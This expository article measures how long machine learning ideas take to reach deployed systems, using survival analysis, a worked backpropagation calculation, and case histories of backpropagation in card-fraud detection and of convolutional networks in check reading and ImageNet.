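# How long machine learning ideas take to reach deployed systems

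## What a research-to-deployment lag is and how to date it

In machine learning, a program learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. New methods usually appear first in research papers, and some later become part of systems people rely on, such as a bank's fraud check or a phone that transcribes speech. The research-to-deployment lag is the time between the two. It matters to people who fund research or plan around it because it helps them estimate when an idea published today will matter in practice. The length of the lag depends heavily on what counts as the start of an idea and what counts as mattering in practice.

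A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results and passes an output to the next layer. To train the network, a computer repeatedly runs examples through it, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A language model, today nearly always a neural network, predicts the next piece of a text and writes by making one such prediction after another.

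### Four dates in the life of an idea

A research-to-deployment lag is the number of years between two stated dates, chosen from four in an idea's history. The first statement is the earliest public document that sets out the idea. The working form is the first published version that does a realistic task well enough for later systems to build on it. First deployment is when a system in ordinary use outside research first relies on the idea. Wide use begins when the idea is the usual method for its task or serves millions of people. By default, the lag runs from first statement to first deployment, because first deployment is when people outside research begin to depend on the idea.

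Four dates make six possible pairs, so one idea can have six different lags, all of them correct. For self-driving cars, these lags differ widely. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. In 2012 he rode on a public highway in a Google prototype, and people in San Francisco can now order a ride from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. The prototype ride came 25 years after the Munich car and was still research. Commercial service came several years later. The lag to wide use can't be measured yet, because Waymo's license covers about 4,000 vehicles in the city, which Brooks considers tiny compared with the number of cars there.

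Brooks allows ten to twenty years for a new idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and another twenty or more for well-engineered software to reach mass adoption. Adoption takes this long even though copying software costs almost nothing, because some businesses wait to see how others fare and some do not want to change how they work. These figures are one experienced researcher's judgment, supported by a few chosen examples, and should be weighed as such. But he seems right to separate the two intervals. Getting a method to work and getting people to adopt it are different problems, so a forecaster can infer little about one interval from the length of the other.

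Medical researchers have worked on the dating problem for longer. In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) cut a list of nearly 200 possible milestones to 11. They looked for milestones that had a clear date, mattered for measuring lags, and left a trace in generally available information. The 11 include the main publication of a study's findings, the first use in patients outside research, and the point at which a treatment becomes standard practice. These three correspond fairly well to first statement, first deployment and wide use. The working form has no such close counterpart and is the least definite of the four dates, since two careful people can disagree about which task was realistic and which result was good enough.

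Even when the milestones are clear, the choice among them can affect the measured lag more than anything else. Hanney and colleagues timed the British response to research on smoking. They counted 26 years from the first evidence linking smoking with ill health to a ban on television advertising, and 54 years from the same evidence to a widespread advertising ban. From the first evidence on passive smoking to widespread smoking bans, they counted 39 years. They concluded that the choice of starting point is to some extent arbitrary and has a major effect on the total.

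A lag means little unless its start and end dates are specified. In medicine, three studies put the time from research to practice at 17 years, and the number became widely quoted. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) found that the three had measured different things. One measured from original research to implementation, another followed citations back through four generations of papers on the care of newborns, and the third measured from a drug's discovery to its sale, with 17 years as the upper limit. Morris and colleagues suspect that the studies agree partly because citation indexes and people's memories reach back only so far, which limits the lag that researchers can find. The choice of end date matters in computing too. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) puts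 the average lag for papers on responsible AI at about one year to a public code repository and more than eight years to a patent.

### Ideas that nobody has used yet

With good dates, we can measure the lag for a single idea. To estimate how long ideas take in general, we also have to account for ideas that have no deployment date.

An invented example has five ideas. Ideas A, B and C entered use 3, 5 and 10 years after they were first stated. Nobody has yet used D, which is 8 years old, or E, which is 20.

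A historian who traces today's deployed systems back to their origins will find only A, B and C. Their mean lag is (3 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 6 years and their median is 5. Both numbers are accurate for those three ideas but misleading for anyone with a new idea, who cannot know whether it will turn out like A or like E. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging lags only from ideas that succeeded. Any history of famous methods is vulnerable to it, because a method has to succeed to become famous.

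D and E need to go back on the list, but neither has a finished lag. We know only that D's lag exceeds 8 years and E's exceeds 20. Statisticians call such observations right-censored, meaning that the event had not happened by the end of the observation period and may never happen. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) points out that censored times understate the true ones. Treating 8 and 20 as finished lags would therefore give a mean (9.2 years) and a median (8 years) that are both too low.

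In *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958), Kaplan and Meier introduced the standard method for using the partial information in censored cases without guessing the rest. Their examples included patients after an operation and vacuum tubes on test. They called the event of interest a "death" but noted that the word could stand for other events. Here, an idea's "death" is its first deployment and its "survival" is the time it remains unused, so the words' usual connotations are reversed.

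The method takes the five ideas in order of age and stops at each deployment. At each stop, one asks what fraction of the ideas still unused and under observation just before that moment remained unused just after it. Multiplying these fractions together gives the estimated share of ideas that stay unused beyond each age. In symbols,

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all deployment times tᵢ up to t,

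where dᵢ is the number of ideas that enter use at time tᵢ and nᵢ is the number still unused and under observation just before it.

| Years since first statement | What happens | Ideas under observation just before | Fraction staying unused | Estimated share still unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A enters use | 5 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | B enters use | 4 | 3/4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | Observation of D ends | 3 | no change | 0.6 |
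| 10 | C enters use | 2 | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | Observation of E ends | 1 | no change | 0.3 |

At year 3, one of the five ideas enters use, so the share still unused falls to 0.8. At year 5, one of the remaining four enters use, and the share falls to three quarters of 0.8, or 0.6. The record of D stops at year 8 without a deployment, so the share stays at 0.6, but D is no longer counted at later ages. That leaves only C and E at year 10, when C enters use and the share falls to half of 0.6, or 0.3. The median lag is the age at which the share still unused first reaches 0.5 or less, so here it is 10 years, twice the median for the deployed ideas alone.

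The jump at year 10 is larger than one idea's equal share of the five because it includes part of D's weight. Each idea starts with a weight of 0.2. Observation of D ends at year 8, so we know only that D will enter use later than that, if at all. The method in effect divides D's weight equally between C and E, the two ideas known to have gone unused for longer, so each carries 0.3 from then on.

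Such a curve also answers the opening question better than an average does. On these invented numbers, a new idea has a 40 percent chance of entering use within five years and a 70 percent chance within ten. If an idea is still unused after five years, the chance that it will still be unused at year 10 is 0.3 / 0.6, or one half. The data don't show what happens after year 20. Kaplan and Meier leave the curve undefined beyond the last observation when that observation is censored, except that it must lie between zero and its last value. An ordinary mean lag can't be calculated for the same reason. Counting at most 20 years for any idea gives a mean of 10.6 years, which is the area under the curve up to that age, compared with the estimate of 6 years from the successes alone.

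Five ideas are too few for a precise estimate. By Kaplan and Meier's formula, the final share of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.24. If D entered use next year, at age 9, the estimated median would fall from 10 to 9. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it would not correct the bias from leaving out censored cases. In one of Kaplan and Meier's examples, with 1,100 items on test, dropping the 250 that had survived their only year of observation would put two-year survival at 0.018, whereas their method gives 0.127. In the same way, leaving out young ideas that are not yet in use makes deployment look much faster than it is.

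The method also assumes that D has the same prospects after year 8 as the other ideas that were still unused by then, which may well be false. Clark and colleagues describe how this assumption fails in medicine when patients leave a trial because they are getting worse, since those patients are not typical of the ones who stay. Kaplan and Meier give an example closer to technology, in which surgeons changed their technique five years ago, so the change affects only recent patients, who also have short records. A fall in the price of computing could similarly bring recent ideas into use sooner than old ones. A curve that takes its later years entirely from old ideas would then overstate how long a recent idea has to wait.

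Ideas that never got onto the list are a harder problem. Kaplan and Meier's estimate can use D and E only because someone recorded them, and researchers forget most failed ideas. The best protection is to draw up the list before looking at outcomes, for instance by following every paper from a given set of conferences forward in time. Collecting cases by reputation misses the forgotten ideas, however carefully one dates each case.

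### Disputed credit and company secrecy

A lag's starting date depends on who is credited with having the idea first. Kaplan and Meier reported in their 1958 paper that Böhmer had proposed their estimate in 1912 and that later authors seemed to have lost sight of it. Measuring the method's lag from 1912 instead of 1958 makes it 46 years longer.

The start date can be uncertain even when nobody disputes it, because an idea can exist before it has a name. Knowledge distillation, for example, trains a small "student" model to reproduce what a larger "teacher" model has learned. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-language guide from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, traces the concept to a 2006 paper and the term to 2015, so the choice of starting point changes the lag by nine years. Under the definition above, the lag starts with the 2006 paper, provided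 that paper sets out the same idea, which is the point at issue in most disputes over credit. The operating system Linux presents the same problem. Its development began in 1991 as a free version of Unix, which Bell Labs had started in 1969, and Brooks dates Microsoft's adoption of Linux to 2012. The lag is 21 years if Linux was a new idea, or 43 if it was a new version of an old one. No general rule settles such cases, but naming the document used as the starting point lets readers who prefer another recalculate the lag.

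Secrecy mostly affects the date of first deployment. A company has no duty to announce which methods its products use, and may have commercial reasons not to. Hanney and colleagues had a similar problem with olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug. They got the date of its animal testing from a later court case over a patent, without which they might have had no date at all. The paper describing its mid-stage trial came out after the next stage had begun. A historian of software who relies on published accounts will likewise tend to date first deployment too late and overestimate the lag.

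Publication can also come after use. Morris and colleagues note that doctors may adopt a treatment before any guideline recommends it. Similarly, a company can build a method and use it in a product for some years before describing it in a paper, which makes the lag on the public record negative. If a company later reveals that it was already using a published method by a certain year, but not when it started, that year sets an upper limit on the lag. Clark and colleagues call this kind of observation left-censored. In their example, a patient's cancer has already returned by the first examination, three months after surgery, so the doctors know only that it came back within those three months.

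## Backpropagation, from 1970 to bank fraud detection

Backpropagation is used to train nearly all of today's neural networks. It calculates, for every parameter in a network, how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. Banks were using it to look for card fraud by about 1992, six years after the paper that made it famous and 22 years after a student in Helsinki first wrote it down.

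### How the algorithm works

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described the method in a four-page *Nature* paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). Each connection between two units has a parameter, which they called a weight. Each unit puts its weighted total, x, through a smooth S-shaped curve, y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

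An invented network, small enough to calculate by hand, has two inputs, one output unit and one "hidden" unit between them. The inputs, 1 and 2, describe a card purchase that turned out to be fraudulent, so the output should be 1. The weights from the inputs to the hidden unit start at 0.4 and −0.2, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit starts at 0.8. To keep the arithmetic simple, the output unit passes on its total without applying the curve.

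The forward pass runs the example through the network. The hidden unit's total is 1 × 0.4 + 2 × (−0.2) = 0, which the curve turns into 0.5. The output is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The error is half the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs, or ½ × (0.4 − 1)² = 0.18.

The backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus. If a affects b and b affects c, the rate at which c changes with a is the product of the two separate rates. The backward pass starts from the output and multiplies these rates to find how the error changes with each earlier quantity.

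| Quantity | Calculation | Rate at which the error changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.4 − 1 | −0.6 |
| Weight from hidden unit to output | −0.6 × 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Hidden unit's output | −0.6 × 0.8 | −0.48 |
| Hidden unit's total | −0.48 × 0.25 | −0.12 |
| Weight from first input | −0.12 × 1 | −0.12 |
| Weight from second input | −0.12 × 2 | −0.24 |

The 0.25 is the curve's slope at the hidden unit's position, calculated as y × (1 − y). All three weights have negative rates, so raising any of them would reduce the error.

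The weight update subtracts a fixed fraction of each rate from its weight. With a fraction of one half, the weights become 0.95, 0.46 and −0.08. A second forward pass gives an output of about 0.55 instead of 0.4, and the error falls from 0.18 to 0.10. Training repeats this cycle many times over many examples.

In a larger network, a hidden unit usually feeds several others, and its rate is the sum of the contributions through each of them. The method is fast because it calculates each rate once and reuses it for everything further back. The obvious alternative is to nudge one weight, run the network again and measure the change in the error, which takes an extra run for every weight. *backstory of backpropagation*, Liu's essay based largely on interviews with the researchers involved, describes NETtalk, a well-known 1980s network with 18,629 weights. For each update, backpropagation needs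 one backward pass instead of the 18,629 extra runs that nudging would have taken.

### Four versions of one idea

Engineers had part of the method by the early 1960s. In control theory, the study of how to steer a system over time, a typical problem is to choose a vehicle's thrust at each moment to use as little fuel as possible on a journey. An early choice affects everything after it, so the engineers started at the end of the journey and worked backwards. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, credits Henry Kelley with a precursor of backpropagation in 1960, followed by work by Arthur Bryson and Stuart Dreyfus. Their methods worked back one stage at a time and did not handle connections that skip stages, or reduce the computation when most parts of a system are not directly connected.

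Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis studied how rounding errors build up over a long computer calculation, which involves asking how a small change at one step affects the final result. Linnainmaa says the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park, according to Griewank's *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012). The thesis contained computer code and covered networks of calculations of any shape, but it did not refer to neural networks, as Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) acknowledges. It was also in Finnish, and Liu found almost no citations of it before the 2010s. Linnainmaa's technique is now called reverse-mode automatic differentiation, and *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) explains that it generalizes backpropagation.

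Paul Werbos arrived at the method while looking for a mathematical model of intelligence. By his own account, he could train multilayer networks by about 1971, as a doctoral student at Harvard, but his committee first doubted that the method would work and later thought it too simple for a thesis. In the thesis he completed in 1974, he used it to fit a statistical model to political data and forecast nationalism. Unlike Linnainmaa, he was using the method to learn from data, though not with a neural network. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber objects that the 1974 thesis lacked Linnainmaa's efficient form, and dates the method's first application to neural networks to a paper Werbos published in 1982. In *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model* (1988), Werbos dates his general formulation to 1974.

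David Rumelhart, a psychologist, rediscovered the method in 1982 without knowing of this work. The 1986 paper contributed evidence that hidden units could learn useful categories by themselves. Its main example was a pair of family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people and 104 facts about who was whose aunt, son or wife. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to name the relative. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, it also got the remaining four right. Its hidden units had learned categories that nobody had given it: one separated English people from Italians, another recorded a person's generation, and a third recorded the branch of the family.

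Four test questions are very few, and naming relatives in an invented family is hardly a realistic task. Pronouncing English text is more realistic, and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski used backpropagation to train a network, NETtalk, to do it. NETtalk dates from about the same time, so 1986 is a reasonable year for backpropagation's working form by either example.

### Who deserves the credit

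Rumelhart and colleagues mentioned that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants of the procedure, but cited neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos. Schmidhuber considers this a serious failure of scholarship, made worse by later surveys that repeated it. He also rejects the argument that backpropagation is only the chain rule, which Leibniz published in 1676. There are many inefficient ways to apply the chain rule to a large network, and he considers the efficient one to be the invention.

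The dispute became public again after Geoffrey Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize and Schmidhuber published a long critique of the award. In his reply, which appears in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), Hinton conceded most of the history: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and Rumelhart had not cited the earlier inventors because they did not know of them. Hinton did claim to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and he thought this made it popular. In a 1995 interview that Liu quotes, Rumelhart similarly accepted that they might have searched the literature better, but said that nobody had really done anything with the earlier discoveries.

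Schmidhuber admits that he has a stake in how people tell this history, which features his own team's work prominently. On backpropagation, though, he is defending other people's priority, and Hinton's reply does not contradict his dates. They disagree mainly about how much credit an inventor deserves if nobody read the work. Liu says that Linnainmaa has "priority but no paternity" and thinks Werbos has the best claim overall.

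The measured lag can differ by 16 years depending on which idea is dated. Linnainmaa first stated the algorithm in 1970, if an unpublished master's thesis counts as a public document. For the idea of using the algorithm to learn from data, 1974 is a better date. A measure of how quickly industry adopted a method that researchers were already discussing should start from 1986. The name doesn't help with dating, because Frank Rosenblatt wrote about "back-propagating" errors in 1962 but meant a different and much cruder rule.

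### Neural networks in the banks

Several banks have a claim to the first neural network for card fraud. The earliest evidence is a February 1990 article about Chase in the trade newspaper American Banker, headlined "Neural Nets Versus Card Fraud." According to its subtitle, Chase's software "learns to detect potential crime," which shows that the software existed but not what learning rule it used or whether it was screening live transactions. The builder of Citigroup's network writes in *Building neural networks* that the network went into the bank's Fraud Early Warning system in 1992, and that to his knowledge no major bank had put one into production before. The network probably used backpropagation, since the book has a chapter on it, but this is weak evidence.

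The case is much stronger for HNC, a San Diego company that sold a fraud detection system called Falcon. HNC applied for a patent on 8 September 1992. The granted version, *Fraud detection using predictive modeling* (Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues, 1998), describes training as showing the network examples, measuring the error and changing the weights to reduce it. For the details it cites the 1986 Nature paper and a chapter called "Theory of the Backpropagation Neural Network." The patent also covers other kinds of predictive model, so it doesn't prove what ran at every bank, but there is little reason to doubt that Falcon used backpropagation.

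Falcon's starting date is less clear. A press release from Visa and HNC, reposted in Strickland (1993), *Visa, HNC Inc. develop neural network as a weapon to fight fraud*, said that HNC had introduced Falcon in September 1992. *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* (Horan, 2014), by an executive at the company that now sells Falcon, also gives 1992 but dates Falcon's neural network models to 1993. News coverage from the time supports 1992. American Banker's *First USA's card-fraud weapon*, evidently from late 1992, reported that First USA Bank had finished testing HNC's network in September and was now running all its transactions through it. The newspaper called First USA the first American financial institution to install such a network, which seems to conflict with its own headline about Chase unless Chase's software was still a trial.

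The early results were modest. First USA found about as much fraud as its human analysts had before, while reviewing about 30 percent fewer accounts. It fed transactions to the network in batches after the purchases had gone through, so the network could stop a thief's later purchases but not the first.

Mellon Bank bought its network from a different company, Nestor, and saw a larger improvement. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* reported that Mellon's investigators had gone from finding one fraud a week to four a day. But Nestor had developed its own learning methods, so Mellon's network may not have used backpropagation and can't be counted as evidence for it. The same article reported that Falcon covered close to 25 million accounts in late 1993. The system that Visa and HNC had announced for checking merchants was not due until 1994.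 By March of that year, there were enough applications for Rumelhart to help write a survey of them, Widrow, Rumelhart and Lehr's *Neural networks* (1994).

Taking First USA in 1992 as the first deployment gives these lags, in years:

| Starting point | First deployment (1992) | 25 million accounts (1993) | Accepted for deep networks (about 2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linnainmaa's thesis, 1970 | 22 | 23 | 40 |
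| Werbos's thesis, 1974 | 18 | 19 | 36 |
| Nature paper, 1986 | 6 | 7 | 24 |

If Chase's software was in regular use by February 1990 and used backpropagation, the lags to first deployment are at least two years shorter. An even earlier candidate is Werbos's use of backpropagation at the US Department of Energy to work out how sensitive a natural gas model was to its assumptions. He told an interviewer that the department would not let him publish for years because the results were politically awkward. He had done the work by August 1987, when he submitted the paper, so counting it would bring the lag from 1970 down to 17 years at most. The table leaves it out because it was an analyst's calculation rather than a system that people relied on day to day.

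Falcon covered enough accounts to meet the test for wide use, which is serving millions of people, only a year after it was first deployed. The last column is included because success in one industry did not convince researchers. Schmidhuber says they took four decades to accept that plain backpropagation could train networks with many layers, and he credits his own team's 2010 results with changing their minds. In an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton says that machine learning researchers lost interest in backpropagation after a rival method, the support vector machine, did better at reading handwritten digits.

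### Why the idea sat unused

Obscure publication is the easiest explanation for the delay. Few neural network researchers could have come across a Finnish thesis on rounding errors, and Werbos's thesis had a title about prediction in the behavioral sciences. Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, recalled that Werbos lent him a copy in 1975 and that it disappeared under other papers on his desk. He later wondered whether a title mentioning neural networks would have made a difference.

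Several people who heard about backpropagation early on turned it down. Werbos says he took it to Marvin Minsky, one of the most influential figures in artificial intelligence, who told him that everybody knew a neuron sends either a 1 or a 0. When Rumelhart explained the method to Hinton in 1982, Hinton argued that it would get stuck in poor solutions, and he spent much of the next few years on another method. When he came back to backpropagation, none of the ten students he asked would help, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend. These accounts come from interviews given years later, and Werbos's should be read with particular caution because he was aggrieved. Hinton's is easier to believe because it reflects badly on him.

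Computers were a constraint. Schmidhuber estimates that computing was about 1,000 times cheaper in 1985 than in 1970, and Minsky said in 1991 that the machines of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for the method. This constraint explains the lack of products better than the lack of demonstrations. In another of the 1986 tests, a network with 17 parameters learned to recognize symmetrical patterns after 1,425 passes through 64 examples. At roughly 100 arithmetic operations per example, the run takes about nine million operations, which a large computer of 1970 could have done in minutes. Shun-ichi Amari and a student had already trained a multilayer network by a related method in the late 1960s.

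The more important obstacle seems to have been that the people who wanted to train multilayer networks had ruled out the kind of unit that backpropagation needs. Their units switched abruptly between 0 and 1, as they believed real neurons did. Such a step has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the slope is undefined. Putting 0 in place of 0.25 in the worked example makes the rates for both input weights zero, so those weights never change. Bernard Widrow, who tried for years to train two layers of such units, said his group "would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. The control engineers and Linnainmaa had the method but no networks to train. The audience shrank further after 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of single-layer networks. By the 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, the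 subject had vanished from artificial intelligence textbooks.

The fraud detector described in HNC's patent needed a mainframe computer and a database with two years of past transactions, labeled to show which accounts had suffered fraud. It also needed customers with a reason to pay, and American card fraud losses had risen 40 percent in a year, to $500 million in 1991. HNC had started neural network research in 1986 on government contracts, and its chief executive said Falcon's networks were first used to find tanks hidden among boulders and trees.

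## Convolutional networks, from digit reading to photo search

A convolutional network is a neural network that detects the same small patterns at every position in an image, so it can recognize a digit or a dog wherever it appears. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to train one on handwritten zip codes. Cash machines were reading checks with such networks by 1993, four years later. Google first used one to search people's personal photos in 2013, 24 years after the 1989 work.

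### Filters, shared weights and pooling

In an ordinary network, each first-layer unit has its own weight for every pixel in the image. A unit that learns to detect a vertical stroke on the left doesn't help detect the same stroke on the right, so another unit has to learn it from other examples. A convolutional network uses filters instead. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network places over one patch of the image after another. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. The totals form a new grid, called a feature map, that records where the filter's pattern occurs. Backpropagation finds the weights, so nobody has to decide in advance which patterns to look for.

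A single row of pixels shows the effect. If 0 is white and 1 is black, the row 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 contains one edge. A filter with the weights −1 and 1 subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbor, which gives 0 0 1 0 0 0, where the 1 marks the edge. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 and the filter gives 0 0 0 1 0 0, so the mark also moves one place to the right.

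Pooling then replaces each group of neighboring results with a single number, usually their average or the largest of them, which discards some detail about position. Taking the largest number in each pair turns both of the filter's results into 0 1 0, so the next layer receives the same input from both pictures. Moving the picture one more pixel would put the mark in the third pair, so pooling cancels out only small movements.

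Later layers apply new filters to the pooled maps to detect combinations of patterns. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) gives the digit 7 as an example. A network can identify it from the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down. The exact positions of these features vary between writers, so a network that relied on those positions would do worse.

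Using the same weights at every position also greatly reduces the number of parameters. LeNet-5, the network in the 1998 paper, takes a 32 × 32 image (1,024 pixels). Its first layer has six filters, each with 5 × 5 weights. Each filter fits at 28 positions along each side of the image, so it produces a feature map of 28 × 28 = 784 units, and the six maps together have 4,704 units. Each unit also adds an adjustable constant, called a bias, to its total.

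| Design of the first layer | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit receives the whole image | 4,704 × (1,024 + 1) | 4,821,600 |
| Each unit receives one 5 × 5 patch | 4,704 × (25 + 1) | 122,304 |
| All units in a feature map share their weights and bias | 6 × (25 + 1) | 156 |

Restricting each unit to a patch cuts the number of parameters by a factor of about 39, and sharing weights cuts it by a further factor of 784. A network with fewer parameters can usually learn from fewer examples, as long as the restrictions suit the task.

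### From the neocognitron to zip codes

The design came from a model of the brain. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed that some cells in the visual system respond to a line in one particular place, and that others combine these cells' signals and so still respond if the line shifts slightly. Kunihiko Fukushima, at the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, simulated a network based on the same plan and described it in *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980). Layers of pattern detectors, in groups with identical weights, alternated with layers of units that responded if any of several neighboring detectors did.

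The neocognitron learned without labels. Whenever Fukushima showed it a digit, the units that responded most strongly changed their weights to favor that pattern, and the other units in the same group copied the change. After 20 showings of each digit from 0 to 4, it could tell the five apart even when he moved or distorted them. It could tell all ten digits apart only when he carefully chose the settings and the way he presented the digits. He expected more feature maps to solve this problem, but his computer had too little memory to test this.

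The neocognitron counts as a first statement of the idea but not as its working form, because telling apart a few clean digits is not a realistic task. Fukushima had published preliminary reports in 1979, so the first statement dates from that year rather than 1980.

LeCun kept the alternating layers but trained the whole network on labeled examples with backpropagation. He was probably not the first to combine the two, since Schmidhuber credits Alex Waibel with doing so in 1987. Waibel worked on speech, where a filter moves along a recording instead of across a picture.

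*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) used 9,298 digits from mail that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Contractors for the Postal Service had already done the hard work of finding the zip codes and separating their digits. The researchers shrank each digit to 16 × 16 pixels, trained the network on 7,291 of them and tested it on the other 2,007. Training took 23 passes through the examples and three days on a workstation. The network misread 10 of the training digits and 102 of the test digits, a test error rate of 5.0 percent.

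An ordinary network with one hidden layer misread 8.1 percent of the same test digits. It had 10,690 parameters and the convolutional network had 9,760, a difference too small to explain much of the gap. The convolutional network's connections were arranged on the assumption that a useful pattern can appear anywhere in the image, and this probably mattered more.

Post office staff can read the digits a machine rejects, so the raw error rate matters less than the number of rejections. The convolutional network had to reject 12.1 percent of the test digits to bring errors on the rest down to 1 percent, and the ordinary network had to reject 19.4 percent. A companion paper, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, reduced the rejections to 9 percent with about a quarter as many parameters. All these figures are slightly optimistic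 because the researchers used the test digits themselves to set the cutoff for rejection.

The trained network ran on a commercially available signal-processing board in a personal computer with a camera, and read 10 to 12 digits a second. 1989 is a good date for the working form because the network did a realistic task on real mail and later systems built directly on it.

### Reading a tenth of American checks

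LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that a check reader became worthwhile for banks when it could read half of all checks with less than 1 percent error, leaving the other half to people. A rough calculation shows that the first zip code network would have missed this threshold. If an amount has five digits, and the network rejects 12.1 percent of digits and misreads 1 percent of the others, all independently, the chance that it accepts all five is 0.879⁵, or about 52 percent. About 5 percent of the accepted amounts would contain a mistake, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.95. The network would therefore read half of all checks correctly but get 2.6 percent wrong, more than twice what the banks would accept. The calculation also assumes that something else has already found the amount on the check and separated its digits.

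The 1998 system handled every step of reading the amount on a check. It first found the areas that might contain the amount, which is difficult on business checks because their layouts vary and they include other numbers, such as the date. It then divided the ink in each area into pieces in several ways, and LeNet-5 scored each piece as a possible character. The system discarded sequences that broke the rules for how people write amounts and chose the best-scoring sequence that remained. If its confidence in the answer was low, it passed the check to a person.

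On 646 business checks, this system read 82 percent correctly, misread 1 percent and rejected 17 percent. The previous system read 68 percent of the same checks correctly, misread 1 percent and rejected 31 percent. People would have had to read about 110 of the checks instead of 200. These checks were machine-printed, so the test gives little evidence of how well the system read handwriting. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the convolutional network. LeCun and colleagues attributed the gain to a larger network with more training data, better use of the rules about amounts, and a design that made the system easier to adjust. They also report that the system was among the first to pass the banks' threshold on a representative mixture of business and personal checks.

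The best record of the deployments is a 2010 survey by LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*. It dates the first commercial use to 1993, in check-reading cash machines in Europe and the United States. Large check-reading machines for banks followed in 1996, and by the late 1990s the system was reading more than 10 percent of all checks in the United States. In these figures, LeCun is reporting on his own invention. The 1998 paper supports the 1996 date, reporting that American banks had used the system in NCR Corporation check readers since June of that year. Its volume figures are inconsistent, with millions of checks a day in most places but millions a month in the introduction. If the 1993 date is wrong and the first use was in 1996, the lag from 1989 is seven years instead of four.

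Other companies later adopted convolutional networks. Microsoft used them to read printed and handwritten text, including Arabic and Chinese. By 2010 Google was using one to find faces and license plates in Street View, its street-level photographs, to protect people's privacy. NEC had a system in Japan that tracked supermarket customers and estimated their age and gender, and several American airports had video surveillance based on the same method.

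Neural networks for images were therefore in practical use well before 2012, contrary to a common account. *How small is big enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2025), a history of the data behind the revival of neural networks, quotes the Google researcher Jeff Dean as saying that in the 1980s and 1990s computers could not handle "anything but small, almost toy-sized problems." The images were small, but reading a tenth of a country's checks was a substantial task. Researchers did lose interest, as Hinton described. According to a 2015 article that LeCun co-wrote, which Souza and colleagues also quote, computer vision researchers ignored neural networks in the late 1990s. The method came into wide use at about the same time, so anyone who judged its progress from the research literature would have missed the deployment.

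### ImageNet and Google's photo search

Recognizing everyday objects in photographs took much longer. ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs introduced in 2009, became the main test. In its annual contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, and an answer counted as an error if the right class was not among a program's five best guesses. In October 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the contest with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was about 15 percent, and the runner-up's was 26 percent, according to the programming guide *Machine Learning with Core ML*.

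AlexNet had five layers of filters, with pooling after some of them, followed by three fully connected layers. Most of this design resembled Fukushima's. AlexNet differed from earlier networks mainly in size, with about 60 million parameters compared with about 60,000 in LeNet-5. Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics processors, chips developed for video games. These chips perform the same simple calculation on many numbers at once, which makes them well suited to applying one filter at every position in an image.

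According to Souza and colleagues, AlexNet grew out of work on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images, each only 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes. Hinton had organized students at a 2008 summer school to label them. The set was small enough for a student to use on a laptop, so researchers could try many designs with little computing power before training a large network.

AlexNet's priority is open to dispute too. Schmidhuber points out that DanNet, a convolutional network from his own team, had already done better than people in a vision contest in 2011. Counting from that result would date the method's revival only a year earlier. The ImageNet result is the more useful starting point for measuring a lag because a company demonstrably acted on it.

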